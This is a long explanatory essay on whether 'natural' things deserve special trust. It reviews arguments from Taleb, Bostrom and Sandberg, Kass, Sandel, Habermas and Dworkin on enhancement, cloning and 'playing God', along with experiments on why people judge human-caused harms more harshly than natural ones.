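Treating ruin as infinitely bad also creates a problem. If any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, then so does any chance that *refusing* a technology leads to ruin. A new plant disease might destroy a staple crop that only genetic modification could have saved. This is very unlikely, but its probability isn't zero, so both choices have infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues would answer that interventions tend to create new dangers, so it is usually better to remove a cause of harm than to add something.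 That may be good advice, but it is another rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the mathematics of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines because they see no systemic risk in them. Vaccines don't cross with wild plants, so the ecological worry about modified crops doesn't apply. But the exemption is awkward, because part of the case against those crops was that almost everybody eats them, and health services give some vaccines to almost every child.

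### Why evolution has not done it already

Bostrom helped devise the reversal test, which challenges people who prefer things as they are, but he and fellow philosopher Anders Sandberg have also worked out what is right about their caution. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg 2008) starts from the poor record of medicine, which by some accounts did more harm than good until about 1900. If doctors often fail to repair a sick body, they will probably find it even harder to improve a healthy one.

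The two philosophers therefore ask why humans haven't already evolved to have a proposed enhancement, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares it to G. K. Chesterton's advice to leave a fence across a road standing until you know what it is for. Three kinds of answer are acceptable.

Some of the trade-offs that shaped the human body have changed. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used even more could have been a serious disadvantage for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food. Where food is plentiful, many people would happily burn more calories in return for more mental energy. The case for drugs that keep people awake is weaker, because sleep does more than save energy. Scientists don't fully understand its other functions,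 so nobody can be sure what the user is giving up.

Evolution may not have produced a trait that people want because the trait would have reduced the number of surviving descendants. A reliable way to switch off fertility would have been a disadvantage in evolutionary terms, but contraception lets people plan their families. Supporters who defend a treatment on these grounds have to say how it would have reduced the number of surviving descendants. If they can't do this for a treatment that seems to make people better at mathematics, for example, it may have an important and possibly dangerous effect that they have missed.

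Evolution can't always produce the best outcome. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Where malaria is common, it would be best if everyone had exactly one. But if both parents have one copy, their child has a 25% chance of inheriting two and a 25% chance of inheriting none. Natural selection can't prevent this, though genetic screening could. Evolution can also be very slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage would need about 230,000 years to spread from 1 in 10,000 people to half the population.

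The challenge is most useful when a change looks like pure gain. For example, removing one variant of the APOE gene from embryos would lower their later risk of Alzheimer's disease. But the variant also reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing mind. Clean water makes the first benefit less important but does not replace the second, so anyone proposing the change should find out more about this possible protection.

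The test may be too easy to pass, however. Bostrom and Sandberg drop this suspicion once someone has found one sufficient reason why evolution didn't make the change, and an inventive person can usually come up with a plausible reason based on life on the African savannah. They accept that a treatment that passes may still fail or have unexpected side effects.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the feeling that improving on nature is hubristic comes partly from prudence rather than ethics. If so, the feeling is a reasonable starting point that should weaken as scientists learn why a trait exists. This reasoning is a poor defence of absolute opposition, and it doesn't address the objection that nobody has the authority to redesign human beings.

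### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Nature's track record on human extinction can be quantified. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had the same chance *m* of wiping it out every year, the probability of surviving that long would be (1 − *m*)^200,000.

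With *m* = 1/14,000, humanity's chance of surviving this long is about 6 in 10 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With *m* = 1/87,000, the chance is about 1 in 10, so we can have only modest confidence that the risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year. Both values of *m* are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

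The method has the great advantage of covering hazards that nobody has thought of, since our ancestors faced those too. But an obvious objection is that only a species that has survived can do the calculation. If it takes 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist will look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the survivors would usually have developed science early. If natural hazards wiped out human-like species after 1,000 years on average, and the step to science happened by chance after a million years on average, nearly all such species would die out first. The few that developed science would typically do so in about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short history behind them. Our long history is therefore still evidence that the risk is low. When they correct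 for the bias, assuming that science depends on one chance step, the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000 at most, and the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then no species could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This gap suggests that chance affects the timing of such steps, although art is not science. Fossils of other mammals provide a separate check, since their extinctions had little to do with whether humans would develop science. Even a high estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, well below both of the 200,000-year ceilings.

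The calculation puts no such limit on new technologies, because our ancestors didn't live with them. If people have survived 30 years of using a technology, the same 1 in 10 standard rules out only an extinction risk above about 7% a year, which is almost no reassurance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example of how high such risks might be. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If such a war had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, then by his estimate the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their firmest upper limit for all natural causes combined.

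Natural hazards can also become more dangerous when people change their surroundings. For example, air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley. The past record of a hazard is therefore a reliable guide only if the risk has stayed the same or fallen.

But the lack of a ceiling on risk isn't evidence of danger. A new design of teapot has no 200,000-year record either, and nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe, because people understand what teapots do. The record is a reason to favour natural things over new ones only to the extent that people lack evidence about what the new things do. People have much less of this evidence for a self-spreading genetic change in wild mosquitoes than for a modified tomato in a sealed greenhouse, although both are equally "unnatural".

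### Natural hazards that humanity survives

A long record of survival also provides very little evidence about harms short of extinction. Humanity could survive a disease that killed one child in five in every generation for 200,000 years, as long as families were large enough to replace the dead. Smallpox killed people for centuries without ending the species, so it doesn't affect the calculation.

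Taleb and colleagues point out that natural selection tends to make diseases less deadly than they would otherwise be, because a disease that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread. Smallpox was still a terrible disease. Similarly, a plant toxin that poisons people may have lasted because it stops animals from eating the plant. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that even some food crops have parts and varieties that aren't safe to eat.

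Vaccination, a human intervention, eradicated smallpox. Before there was any evidence about the vaccine, a parent had some reason to be wary of it. Once doctors could compare deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, a parent who preferred to risk the natural disease could no longer defend that choice as caution under ignorance.

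## The view that naturalness and human limits matter in themselves

Many people who object to cloning or genetic enhancement think the practice itself is wrong, not just that its risks are unknown, and that their reaction is a way of noticing this. On their view, someone who recoils from human cloning has seen something about cloning rather than answered an easier question in place of a hard one. People can similarly see that a remark was cruel without working out its effects.

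Several philosophers and many religious writers hold versions of this view, but they disagree about what people are perceiving. The simplest answer, that unnatural things are wrong because they are unnatural, faces an old objection.

### Mill's dilemma

The objection comes from John Stuart Mill's *Nature*, published posthumously in 1874. Mill distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, nature is everything that happens and whatever causes it. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water, so shipbuilding is as natural as a storm. Nobody can disobey nature in this sense, because a man who swallows poison follows natural laws as closely as one who eats a meal.

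In the second meaning, nature is what happens without human agency. "Follow nature" is then contradictory advice, because the point of acting is to change what would otherwise happen. So a rule against unnatural acts forbids either nothing or everything useful. Nature is also a poor moral example. Mill observes that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another, including killing, also happens in nature.

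The best reply is to give up the general rule. A person can treasure an old friendship partly for its history without thinking that everything old is precious. Similarly, she can think it matters that nobody chooses a child's genes while seeing no value in smallpox. Mill's dilemma doesn't apply to her, but she can no longer object to something just because it's unnatural. She has to explain why this particular natural fact matters.

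### Kass on repugnance

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, called for a ban on cloning people. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. His claim is that revulsion can be evidence, and the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Some revulsion is sound even though nobody can fully justify it. The risk of genetic disease doesn't explain the horror of incest between father and daughter, and we would distrust anyone who thought it did.
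2. Revulsion at cloning is of this kind. Believers and atheists share it, as do scientists and people in the street, and it isn't just a reaction to novelty.
3. The revulsion is therefore evidence that cloning violates something important, and anyone who wants to allow cloning has to show that it doesn't.

The second premise is the difficult one. The immediacy of the reaction doesn't help either side, since people also see a chair immediately, though Sunstein took it as a sign of a heuristic. Kass needs a way to tell revulsion at a real wrong from revulsion that is only prejudice. Many white Americans once felt horror at marriages between black and white people, and they also thought their horror needed no argument. Kass has also changed where he draws the line. In 1972 he argued that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. By 1998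 he drew the line at cloning, though he still saw IVF as a first step towards manufacturing children.

He replies that reason can partly explain the revulsion. A cloned child would have the genes of someone who came before her, and people would always compare her with the original. Defenders of cloning say that genes are not identity, but Kass notices that they also forbid cloning anyone without consent. He asks why anyone would need Mel Gibson's permission to clone him if the clone wouldn't be Mel Gibson. The point is clever but not decisive, because I can object to a stranger publishing my medical records even though my records aren't me.

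A friend asked Kass whether he would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and somebody then invented sex. Kass answers that human life could never have arisen without sexual reproduction, because only sexual animals look beyond themselves for a partner, and he traces love and social life to that search. So he isn't defending whatever is natural, and he escapes Mill's dilemma. But he also claims that only the lowest forms of life reproduce asexually, which is wrong, since some all-female species of whiptail lizard do so too. And even if love couldn't have evolved without sex, a cloned child could grow up and fall in love like anyone else.

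### Born or made

A better argument concerns the relationship between parents and child. Kass argues that in ordinary reproduction, a couple accept whatever child arrives. Parents who clone would instead create a child according to a plan, which would place them above the child as a maker is above the thing he makes. Kass calls this despotism, even when the parents are kind.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a similar argument from the child's perspective. *Playing God* (Simons, 2022) quotes his warning that genetically programmed people might no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, or as born equal to earlier generations. He argues that free and equal people need to be able to see themselves in both ways, and that this becomes difficult for someone whom other people have designed. He concludes that genetically enhancing newborns is wrong, whether or not it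 damages their health.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, shares the unease about genetic enhancement but rejects the argument that it threatens children's autonomy. Nobody chooses their own genes, so a child whose traits come from chance is no freer than one whose parents selected them. Concern for children's autonomy also doesn't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

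The first of these replies answers the worry about authorship better than the worry about equality. Suppose one violinist got her musical ear by chance and another because her parents ordered it. Neither chose it, but only the second lives with people who decided what she should be good at and who may be disappointed if she prefers football. A defender of Habermas could add that a child can refuse to practise but can't reject the genes her parents chose. Still, Habermas's second premise is a guess about how designed people would feel, and a woman who learned that her parents had picked her genes to protect her from heart disease might simply be grateful.

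### Sandel on life as a gift

Sandel looks for an objection to enhancement that would remain if it were safe and available to everyone. One of his cases is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex. The method destroyed no embryos, and the clinic offered it only to families who wanted to balance sons and daughters, so it was unlikely to leave a country short of girls. Anyone still uneasy about it must have a reason other than the loss of embryos or a skewed sex ratio.

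His own reason is that enhancement expresses a drive to master everything, including human nature. He argues that knowing people's talents are not wholly their own doing supports humility, solidarity, and a bearable level of responsibility. If people could choose their children's talents, he thinks, they would gradually stop seeing them as gifts. He concludes that there is a moral reason against enhancement even when it is safe and nobody is forced into it.

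In Sandel's view, parents learn humility because they can't choose the children they get. The theologian William F. May calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden". Enhancement could make people responsible for too much. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Chance also encourages solidarity. Healthy people share an insurance pool with the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. Sandel thinks successful people likewise have a reason to share what they earn, because their talents were luck.

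The argument about solidarity is the weakest of these. A girl whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics has done no more to earn it than a girl who inherited one, so she has just as much reason to share its rewards. She may not be any prouder of it, either. In his Prospect magazine essay *Playing God* (1999), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observes that people take pride in beauty they were born with but can take none in a cosmetic surgeon's work.

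A post on an academic blog, Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), suggests a better version of the argument, in which people come to see *other* people's talents, or lack of them, as somebody's responsibility. In most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with Down syndrome is already usually a matter of choice, even if the parents only chose to skip the test. Neighbours who think the parents chose the disability may be less willing to help pay for the child's care, even if nobody ever takes credit for bought genes.

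A review in the Catholic magazine Commonweal notes that, for Sandel, a gift doesn't require a giver. Calling a talent a gift may mean only that it is beyond our control, but that is also true of leukaemia, which nobody thinks parents should welcome.

### Why medicine is different

Sandel answers that healing honours nature because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish and doesn't override them. Kass says therapy requires an existing patient and a norm of health. He doesn't object in principle to gene therapy in the womb, but he says cloning doesn't heal anybody.

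Both of them need a line between restoring health and improving on it, and Sandel himself describes a case that shows how vague that line is. Two boys may both be expected to reach an adult height of five feet two, one because he lacks growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Other people will treat them alike, so it is hard to justify giving the hormone to only one. American regulators eventually approved it for healthy boys with a predicted height under five feet three, which raises the question of why boys predicted to reach five feet four shouldn't qualify. Slowing ageing is even harder to classify, because it could prevent heart disease and dementia, which sounds like medicine, but also extend life far beyond the usual human lifespan.

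The line between treatment and enhancement can be vague and still be real, though. Treating leukaemia is plainly different from choosing to have a child who will be good at basketball. Sandel also avoids an inconsistency. Defenders of enhancement point out that ambitious parents already drill their children with tutors and coaches. He agrees that this is similar in spirit and concludes that there is something wrong with the drilling too. He therefore objects to an attitude rather than to genetic technology specifically, which makes his position easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to ban.

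### What religious writers mean by playing God

According to Simons, the phrase "playing God" seems to have started in medicine, where it referred to life-and-death decisions such as which patients should get a scarce treatment. Its most literal meaning is making decisions that people used to leave to God. This meaning raises a problem that theologians call the God of the gaps. If God's territory is whatever humans can't yet understand or control, it shrinks every time medicine advances.

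Other religious writers reject the idea that powerful technology trespasses on God's territory. *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality*, an article in the Catholic publication Our Sunday Visitor, begins with a friend accusing AI developers of playing God while everyone else nods. The writer, a father of seven, thinks of old family gravestones with the names of half a dozen children who died before age ten. Vaccines and sewers ended most such deaths, and hardly anyone calls them playing God. The Second Vatican Council taught that human achievements are a sign of God's grace and do not compete with his power. The Catholic Church's guidance on gene therapy recommends caution and more study, and firmly rules out only forms that involve something else the Church considers wrong, such as IVF.

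The article quotes the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, who says that playing God means "occupying a role we cannot fill". On this account, humans are stewards who develop what God has made, and they go wrong when they act as if they had no limits. The same gene therapy could therefore be good stewardship at one company and playing God at another whose founders promised to abolish death.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Simons cites, warns against using "playing God" as a name for any wrongdoing. Vukov's account avoids this, because claiming a role one can't fill is a different fault from greed or cruelty. But it would not help regulators much, because they would have to judge the attitude of a company's founders to creation, which is harder than inspecting its laboratory.

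### Playing God without God

An atheist may wonder how anyone can usurp the role of a God who doesn't exist. Coady, whose answer Simons discusses, says that God would be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and that humans, who are none of these, go wrong when they act as though they were. Engineers who tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, for instance, might need to foresee the effect on every monsoon. An atheist can accept all of this, but it restates the argument from ignorance in religious language, and better climate models would weaken it.

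Simons instead thinks the charge of playing God often concerns questions that no amount of knowledge could answer but that every society has to settle anyway. For example, dying is gradual, but the law must treat a patient as either alive or dead because her family has to know whether to bury her. An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* uses the comparison of a mountain, whose height above sea level is a fact but whose area depends on where people agree that it stops.

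Simons calls such lines symbolic distinctions, like those between the living and the dead, persons and things, and the natural and the artificial. They are conventions, but people argue about them less when they seem to come from outside, and religion has traditionally made them seem so. A scientist who redraws one of these lines claims an authority that science can't provide. When the biologist Craig Venter was trying to build a synthetic form of life, the campaigning organisation ETC Group complained that he had breached a boundary of society. On this reading, the complaint makes sense even if there is no God and the microbe is harmless.

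Simons considers why we shouldn't redraw the lines whenever it is convenient if they are only conventions. He replies that criticism of one line relies on others. Someone who wants to drop the distinction between nature and culture because it harms people still relies on the distinction between people and things. So nobody can do without all such lines at once, but this doesn't protect any particular line. For example, American law once treated enslaved people as property, and those who feared that abolition would overturn their social order were right about the effect but wrong to resist it. Simons accepts that the lines can change and says he doesn't find playing-God arguments decisive. He explains what an unbeliever might mean by the charge, but this doesn't show that the charge is true.

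### Dworkin on the fear of losing moral boundaries

In Prospect, Dworkin finds the usual objections to cloning (physical danger, unfair access and a loss of human variety) too weak to explain reactions like that of the European Parliament, which declared that no circumstances could justify human cloning. The remaining objection is that cloning is playing God, but he finds it unclear what this forbids. People have always fought natural disasters and diseases, and he asks how inventing penicillin differs from using engineered genes to cure something worse.

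Dworkin (2000), in *Sovereign virtue*, argues that morality depends on a boundary between what is up to chance and what is up to us. Suppose people lived for 800 years instead of 80. A fatal crash at age 30 now takes away about 50 years of life, but it would then take away about 770, and driving might seem unforgivably reckless. When science moves the boundary, people no longer know which of their convictions still apply. In his view, the terror of genetic engineering is "a fear of losing our grip on what is wrong" rather than a fear of doing wrong. He concludes that people should go ahead and accept the consequences, because the alternative is cowardice.

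If Dworkin is right, people who react this way correctly sense that the rules are about to change, but that doesn't make the change wrong. The best reply is that losing a boundary can be a real loss. If unchosen talents do support solidarity, people who fear designed children have noticed something valuable that may disappear, and calling them cowards doesn't answer their concern. Dworkin would need to show that people could build something as good around the new boundary. But he is surely right that refusing a technology doesn't restore the old boundary. Once a prenatal test exists, a couple who decline it have made a choice their grandparents never faced.

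### Objections that survive full information

Psychologists can test one consequence of the view that these reactions are moral perceptions. Suppose an opponent of human cloning learns from people she trusts that it has become as safe as ordinary conception and would help many infertile couples. If she was being cautious about unknown risks, her opposition should fade. If she was applying a useful rule outside its proper range, it should weaken when she sees that the reason for the rule doesn't apply. But if she has perceived a wrong in cloning itself, her objection should survive. Kass thinks that manufacturing children dehumanises them however well they turn out, and Simons expects that more information would not settle such disputes.

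A lingering feeling is not enough to pass Fried's test, however. Like the illusion of Kahneman's two horses, it could persist in someone who admits that she has no objection to cloning. A person also has to stand by the objection, which is why it matters whether her opposition is absolute. Even then she could be wrong, since people can hold mistaken principles for a lifetime.

Kass and Sandel both welcome medicine, so people who share their view should accept a gene therapy for a fatal childhood disease once it is safe, but still oppose an equally safe treatment that makes healthy children taller. Neither Kass nor Sandel defends a rule that would reject both treatments.

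Information about things other than health risks could also matter. Sandel predicts that designing children would erode humility and solidarity, and it would count against this prediction if designed children grew up to be as modest and generous as anyone else. He could still object to their parents' wish to design them.

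## Whether people judge equal harms more harshly when humans cause them

It is hard to show that people judge a harm more harshly because humans caused it, since human-caused disasters differ from natural ones in many other ways. Someone who is angrier about an oil company's spill than about a storm may think the spill did more damage. Psychologists test this by keeping the harm the same and changing only its cause.

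### The same loss from a different cause

Siegrist and Sütterlin found in four experiments, including the comparison of the two oil spills, that people judged equal harms more harshly when humans caused them. *Judged seriousness of environmental losses* (Brown, Nannini and colleagues, 2002) had earlier found the same for other environmental damage. Most participants in that study were consistent from one judgment to the next, and changing the mix of losses on the list had little effect on their answers, so they were not answering at random.

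Ratings can show that the cause matters but not how much, because nobody knows how much worse a harm seems with each extra point on the scale. It would be more informative to measure how many more deaths a natural harm must cause to seem as bad as a human-caused one. If people thought a natural oil seep that killed 1,500 birds was exactly as bad as a platform leak that killed 1,200, the human cause would count for as much as 300 dead birds, a modest adjustment. If the seep had to kill 50,000 birds to seem as bad, the cause would matter far more to people than the number of deaths.

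### Ten pairs of misfortunes

In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 participants, mostly American students, to compare ten pairs of harms to people, each with a mainly natural version and a mainly artificial one. For example, participants compared burns from lightning with electrical burns from a downed power line, after reading that the burns were equally severe. For each pair, they said which event seemed scarier, more dangerous, more likely, more unfair and worse, and which they would prefer if one had to happen. They could also answer that there was no difference.

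In all ten pairs, significantly more people preferred the natural version. They preferred severe sunburn from a day at the beach to severe sunburn from a tanning bed by 136 to 13, and lung cancer from genes to lung cancer from smoking by 81 to 44. Rudski and colleagues also tested each person's answers across the ten pairs. Ninety-seven people significantly preferred natural hazards, compared with about nine expected by chance, and nobody significantly preferred artificial ones. This means the overall result doesn't come from a few people with strong views.

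Some of the pairs are badly matched, however. The sunburns may be equal, but one person also got to enjoy a day at the beach. Another pair compares a dog bite with a stabbing, and a stabbing victim also has to live with knowing that someone wanted to hurt her.

Asking people which event is worse comes closer to measuring the human-cause penalty than asking which they prefer. In seven of the ten pairs, more people thought the artificial version was worse. In one pair, 30 elderly people died either in a heatwave or from carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide deaths seemed worse to 124 participants and the heatwave deaths to 16, while 42 saw no difference. Food poisoning seemed about equally bad whether it came from a fast-food restaurant or an organic one. In the remaining two pairs, more people thought the natural version was worse, with lightning judged worse than the power line by 61 to 40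 and inherited lung cancer judged worse than lung cancer from smoking by 83 to 28.

People preferred lightning to the power line by 86 to 28, although 127 of them found lightning scarier and only 27 found the power line scarier. Since 127 and 86 add up to 28 more than the number of participants, at least 28 people must have preferred lightning even though it scared them more. People also preferred inherited cancer. So a group can prefer a natural hazard without judging the artificial one to be worse.

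One explanation is that people don't want to be at fault. A second group of 91 people compared the same events and said which seemed more the victim's own choice or responsibility. For lung cancer, 86 chose smoking and one chose genes. For the burns, 69 chose stepping on the power line and six chose the lightning. Someone might find inherited cancer more frightening and unfair but still prefer it to cancer she brought on herself. Rudski and colleagues suggest that people may prefer natural hazards as a way of deflecting blame.

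This can't explain every pair. The second group was more likely to hold the victim responsible for temporary paralysis from a poisonous frog than from nerve gas (37 to 13), but the first group preferred the frog by 71 to 21. Nerve gas may have made them think of an attack.

### Whether feelings explain the difference

Siegrist and Sütterlin explain the penalty by the affect heuristic, in which people judge how bad something is by how it makes them feel. Their results fit this explanation. People felt worse about a spill when humans caused it, and people who felt worse judged the outcome more harshly. Once the researchers controlled for those feelings, the cause made no further difference to people's judgments, a pattern psychologists call full mediation.

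This is good evidence that feelings and judgments go together, but weaker evidence that the feelings come first. People may be expressing a single attitude both when they say how they feel and when they rate how bad an outcome is. If so, controlling for one answer would remove most of the link between the other answer and whether humans caused the harm, regardless of whether the feeling or the judgment came first.

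In the ten pairs of misfortunes, judgments of badness seem to follow fear and outrage closely, which fits the affect explanation. The second group also said which event in each pair outraged them more. In three pairs, people did not judge the artificial event to be worse, and these are the only three in which the natural event provoked more fear or more outrage. People found lightning scarier than the power line, and they felt more outrage about food poisoning from the organic restaurant. Inherited cancer provoked more fear and more outrage than cancer from smoking. Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, and the outrage ratings came from different people.

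Rudski and colleagues found that people who thought artificial hazards were scarier, more dangerous and worse than natural ones also tended to prefer the natural ones more strongly. They estimated that someone who saw no difference in scariness, danger or badness would still prefer the natural hazards by 0.27 points, on a scale where zero meant no preference. This remaining preference is small but statistically clear, so something other than fear and perceived danger contributes to it.

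### What people say they would pay

In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), Kahneman and three co-authors asked people how much they would pay to prevent or remedy various threats to public health or the environment, described as having either a human or a natural cause. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, though the effect was not large.

Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect Of Varying The Causes Of Environmental Problems*, carried out a similar study in the Netherlands. They found that people would pay significantly more to correct problems that humans caused, which they call the outrage effect. They found no support for a separate hypothesis about moral responsibility, presumably the idea that people pay more to repair damage they feel responsible for. They also tried two common ways of getting more realistic answers, and both lowered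 the amounts people said they would pay. One is "cheap talk", which usually means warning people that survey respondents tend to exaggerate what they would pay. The other is to make the survey "consequential", usually by telling people that their answers could affect what happens.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that when people state payments like these, they are expressing attitudes in dollars. Visitors to a San Francisco museum judged up to 19 of 37 public issues, each using only one kind of scale. The issues ranked in nearly the same order by what people would pay as by how strongly people supported action, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation between payments and ratings of importance was 0.76. If payments and ratings express the same attitude, finding the penalty in both isn't much more convincing than finding it in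 one.

People may be reacting to the act rather than the harm. In research on jury awards that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the resulting harm was severe or mild, although they wanted to punish it more when the harm was severe. Outrage is a reaction to what somebody did, so a person who answers a question about an oil spill by reporting her outrage would care a great deal about who caused it and not much about how many birds died.

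### Blame and preventability

If outrage explains the penalty, people who seem to be judging the harm may actually be blaming a wrongdoer. Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss*, tested part of this idea by attributing identical losses to four different causes. For example, the loss of a herd of elk or a large stand of trees could result from illegal behaviour, carelessness, economic and population growth, or a natural event.

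People judged the losses most serious when illegal behaviour or carelessness caused them. They judged losses from economic growth only slightly less serious, and losses from natural events much less serious. Growth usually has no single culprit and need not involve breaking any law, so if people were reacting only to individual wrongdoing, they should have judged losses from growth about as leniently as natural ones. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that they blamed society as a whole.

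Rudski and colleagues tried to rule out blame as the explanation statistically. They compared average preferences in the ten pairs with the second group's ratings of outrage and of the victim's and perpetrator's responsibility. No correlation was statistically significant, and people still preferred natural hazards after the researchers took all three ratings into account. This is weak evidence because, with only ten pairs, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations with victim responsibility and with outrage were both 0.42, which could reflect a real and fairly strong connection.

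Preventability is a different explanation. A leaking platform may seem worse than a natural seep because someone could have stopped it, even if nobody deserves blame. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999) asked 68 people to rate five natural and 28 technological hazards. On average, participants rated the two kinds as posing a similar overall risk to the environment, but rated the natural hazards as far less avoidable. The study didn't compare equal harms, so it can't measure the human-cause penalty. But it does show that people are likely to assume human-caused harm was easier to avoid, unless a description says otherwise. Brown and colleagues suggest that this assumption partly explains why natural losses seem less serious.

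An experimenter could separate cause from preventability by describing a natural seep that engineers knew about and could easily have capped, and a platform leak that no precaution would have stopped. People who care about preventability should think the seep is worse, while people who care about a human cause should think the leak is worse. A better design would also include versions in which engineers could have stopped both spills or neither, so that the two could be compared with preventability held constant.

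### Recurrence and disbelief

A harm can also seem worse if people expect it to happen again. A leak on one platform might mean the company maintains its other platforms badly. But this doesn't clearly make natural harms seem less bad, because a natural seep may go on leaking for centuries.

Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, largely exclude this explanation with an online game for real money. Their 3,031 participants played two rounds, each time with a different stranger. A round worked as follows:

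1. Each player chooses a cautious or a greedy option. The cautious one normally pays a fixed sum. The greedy one pays more if the other player is cautious, but if both players are greedy, neither gets anything.
2. The computer draws a ball from an urn in which 40% of the balls are red. If the ball is red, both players get nothing, whatever they chose.

The players knew the contents of the urn and how often other people chose each option. The researchers focused on greedy players who earned nothing in the first round. Some learned that the other player's greed and their own had together caused the loss, while others learned that a red ball had caused it. In the second round, 45% of the players with a human-caused loss switched to the cautious option, compared with 24% of those with a natural one. About a third of those who didn't learn the cause switched.

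In the second round, the odds were the same and players had a new partner, so a player who understood the rules had no reason to think that a human-caused loss in the first round was more likely to happen again. She also had no reason to doubt that the losses were equal, since she earned nothing in either case.

But the game makes preventability a stronger explanation. When two greedy players earn nothing, each would have been paid if she had been cautious, whereas caution wouldn't have helped when the ball is red. A player therefore has a reason to regret her choice only after the human-caused loss. The experiment also measured what people did next rather than how bad they thought the loss was.

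Another result is harder to explain by regret. Diekert and colleagues offered some players the chance to find out why an adverse event had happened, and 68% were interested. About half offered to pay, although knowing the cause could not improve their prospects. This might be ordinary curiosity, but it suggests that people care about where a harm came from.

Doubts about whether the harms are equal are a more serious problem for the written descriptions. The two oil spills kill the same number of birds, but the descriptions that Siegrist reproduces give the amount of oil only as "large". Readers might imagine that more oil escaped from the platform, or that the platform spill also killed fish and ruined beaches. They would then rate that spill as worse because they thought it did more harm.

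Siegrist and Sütterlin's comparison of energy sources has a similar weakness. They gave participants identical risk information about nuclear and solar power, but participants still evaluated nuclear power more negatively. They interpreted this as evidence that people's feelings about each energy source affected how they understood the information. But participants could also have reached this result by trusting the experimenters only partly. Someone who had believed that nuclear power was ten times as risky as the experimenters' figure, and that solar power was about as risky as the figure, would then lower her estimate for nuclear power but still think it was riskier than solar. She might be wrong about nuclear power, but she wouldn't be treating equal risks differently. The comparison also provides little evidence about nature as a cause of harm, because people build both solar panels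 and reactors.

Rudski and colleagues reduced the problem by showing participants both events side by side and telling them the outcomes were equal, though they admit that some may have ignored this. The heatwave pair is somewhat reassuring because, as they point out, carbon monoxide is a more peaceful way to die. A participant who ignored the instruction and imagined the deaths accurately should have judged the heatwave worse, but most people judged the carbon monoxide deaths worse.

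### Natural and synthetic drugs

People also favour natural things when they expect a benefit. Psychologist Brian Meier of Gettysburg College and colleagues, including Eric Osorio, told volunteers they were taking part in a personality study, then offered them a natural or synthetic pain reliever as a thank-you gift. About 86% of the 109 people in the first experiment chose the natural one, as did about 93% of the 100 people in the second.

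*People overwhelmingly choose "natural" products, from chocolate to drugs* (Dolan, 2024) describes four later experiments by Meier and others. In one, 52 students could volunteer to receive a natural or synthetic blood-clotting drug through a finger prick. A research assistant in a lab coat prepared gloves and alcohol wipes, but there was no needle or drug. Of the students who agreed to take part, 73% chose the natural version. With so few people, the true figure could easily be as low as 60% or as high as 85%.

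The other experiments had larger samples. In a test of grip strength, 84% of 174 students chose a "natural" performance drink over a "synthetic" one, though both were water. Another experiment offered 98 students a taste of chocolate made with natural or synthetic cocoa, after warning them that the cocoa might upset their stomachs. Of those who volunteered, 84% chose the natural kind. In a third, 66% of 200 people in and around a university campus took a sticker with natural ink. They also thought the natural stickers looked better and were of higher quality. Few people are likely to have worried about a sticker's health effects, so caution about unknown chemicals probably isn't the whole explanation.

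These experiments involve real choices, which makes them more convincing than surveys about imaginary drugs. But they don't compare options that people believed to be equal. Someone told only that one pain reliever was natural might reasonably guess that it was gentler. Defenders of caution similarly think it is reasonable to distrust human-made things when people know little else about them. The earlier work with chemically identical foods and medicines came closer to a fair comparison, and many people still preferred the natural ones.

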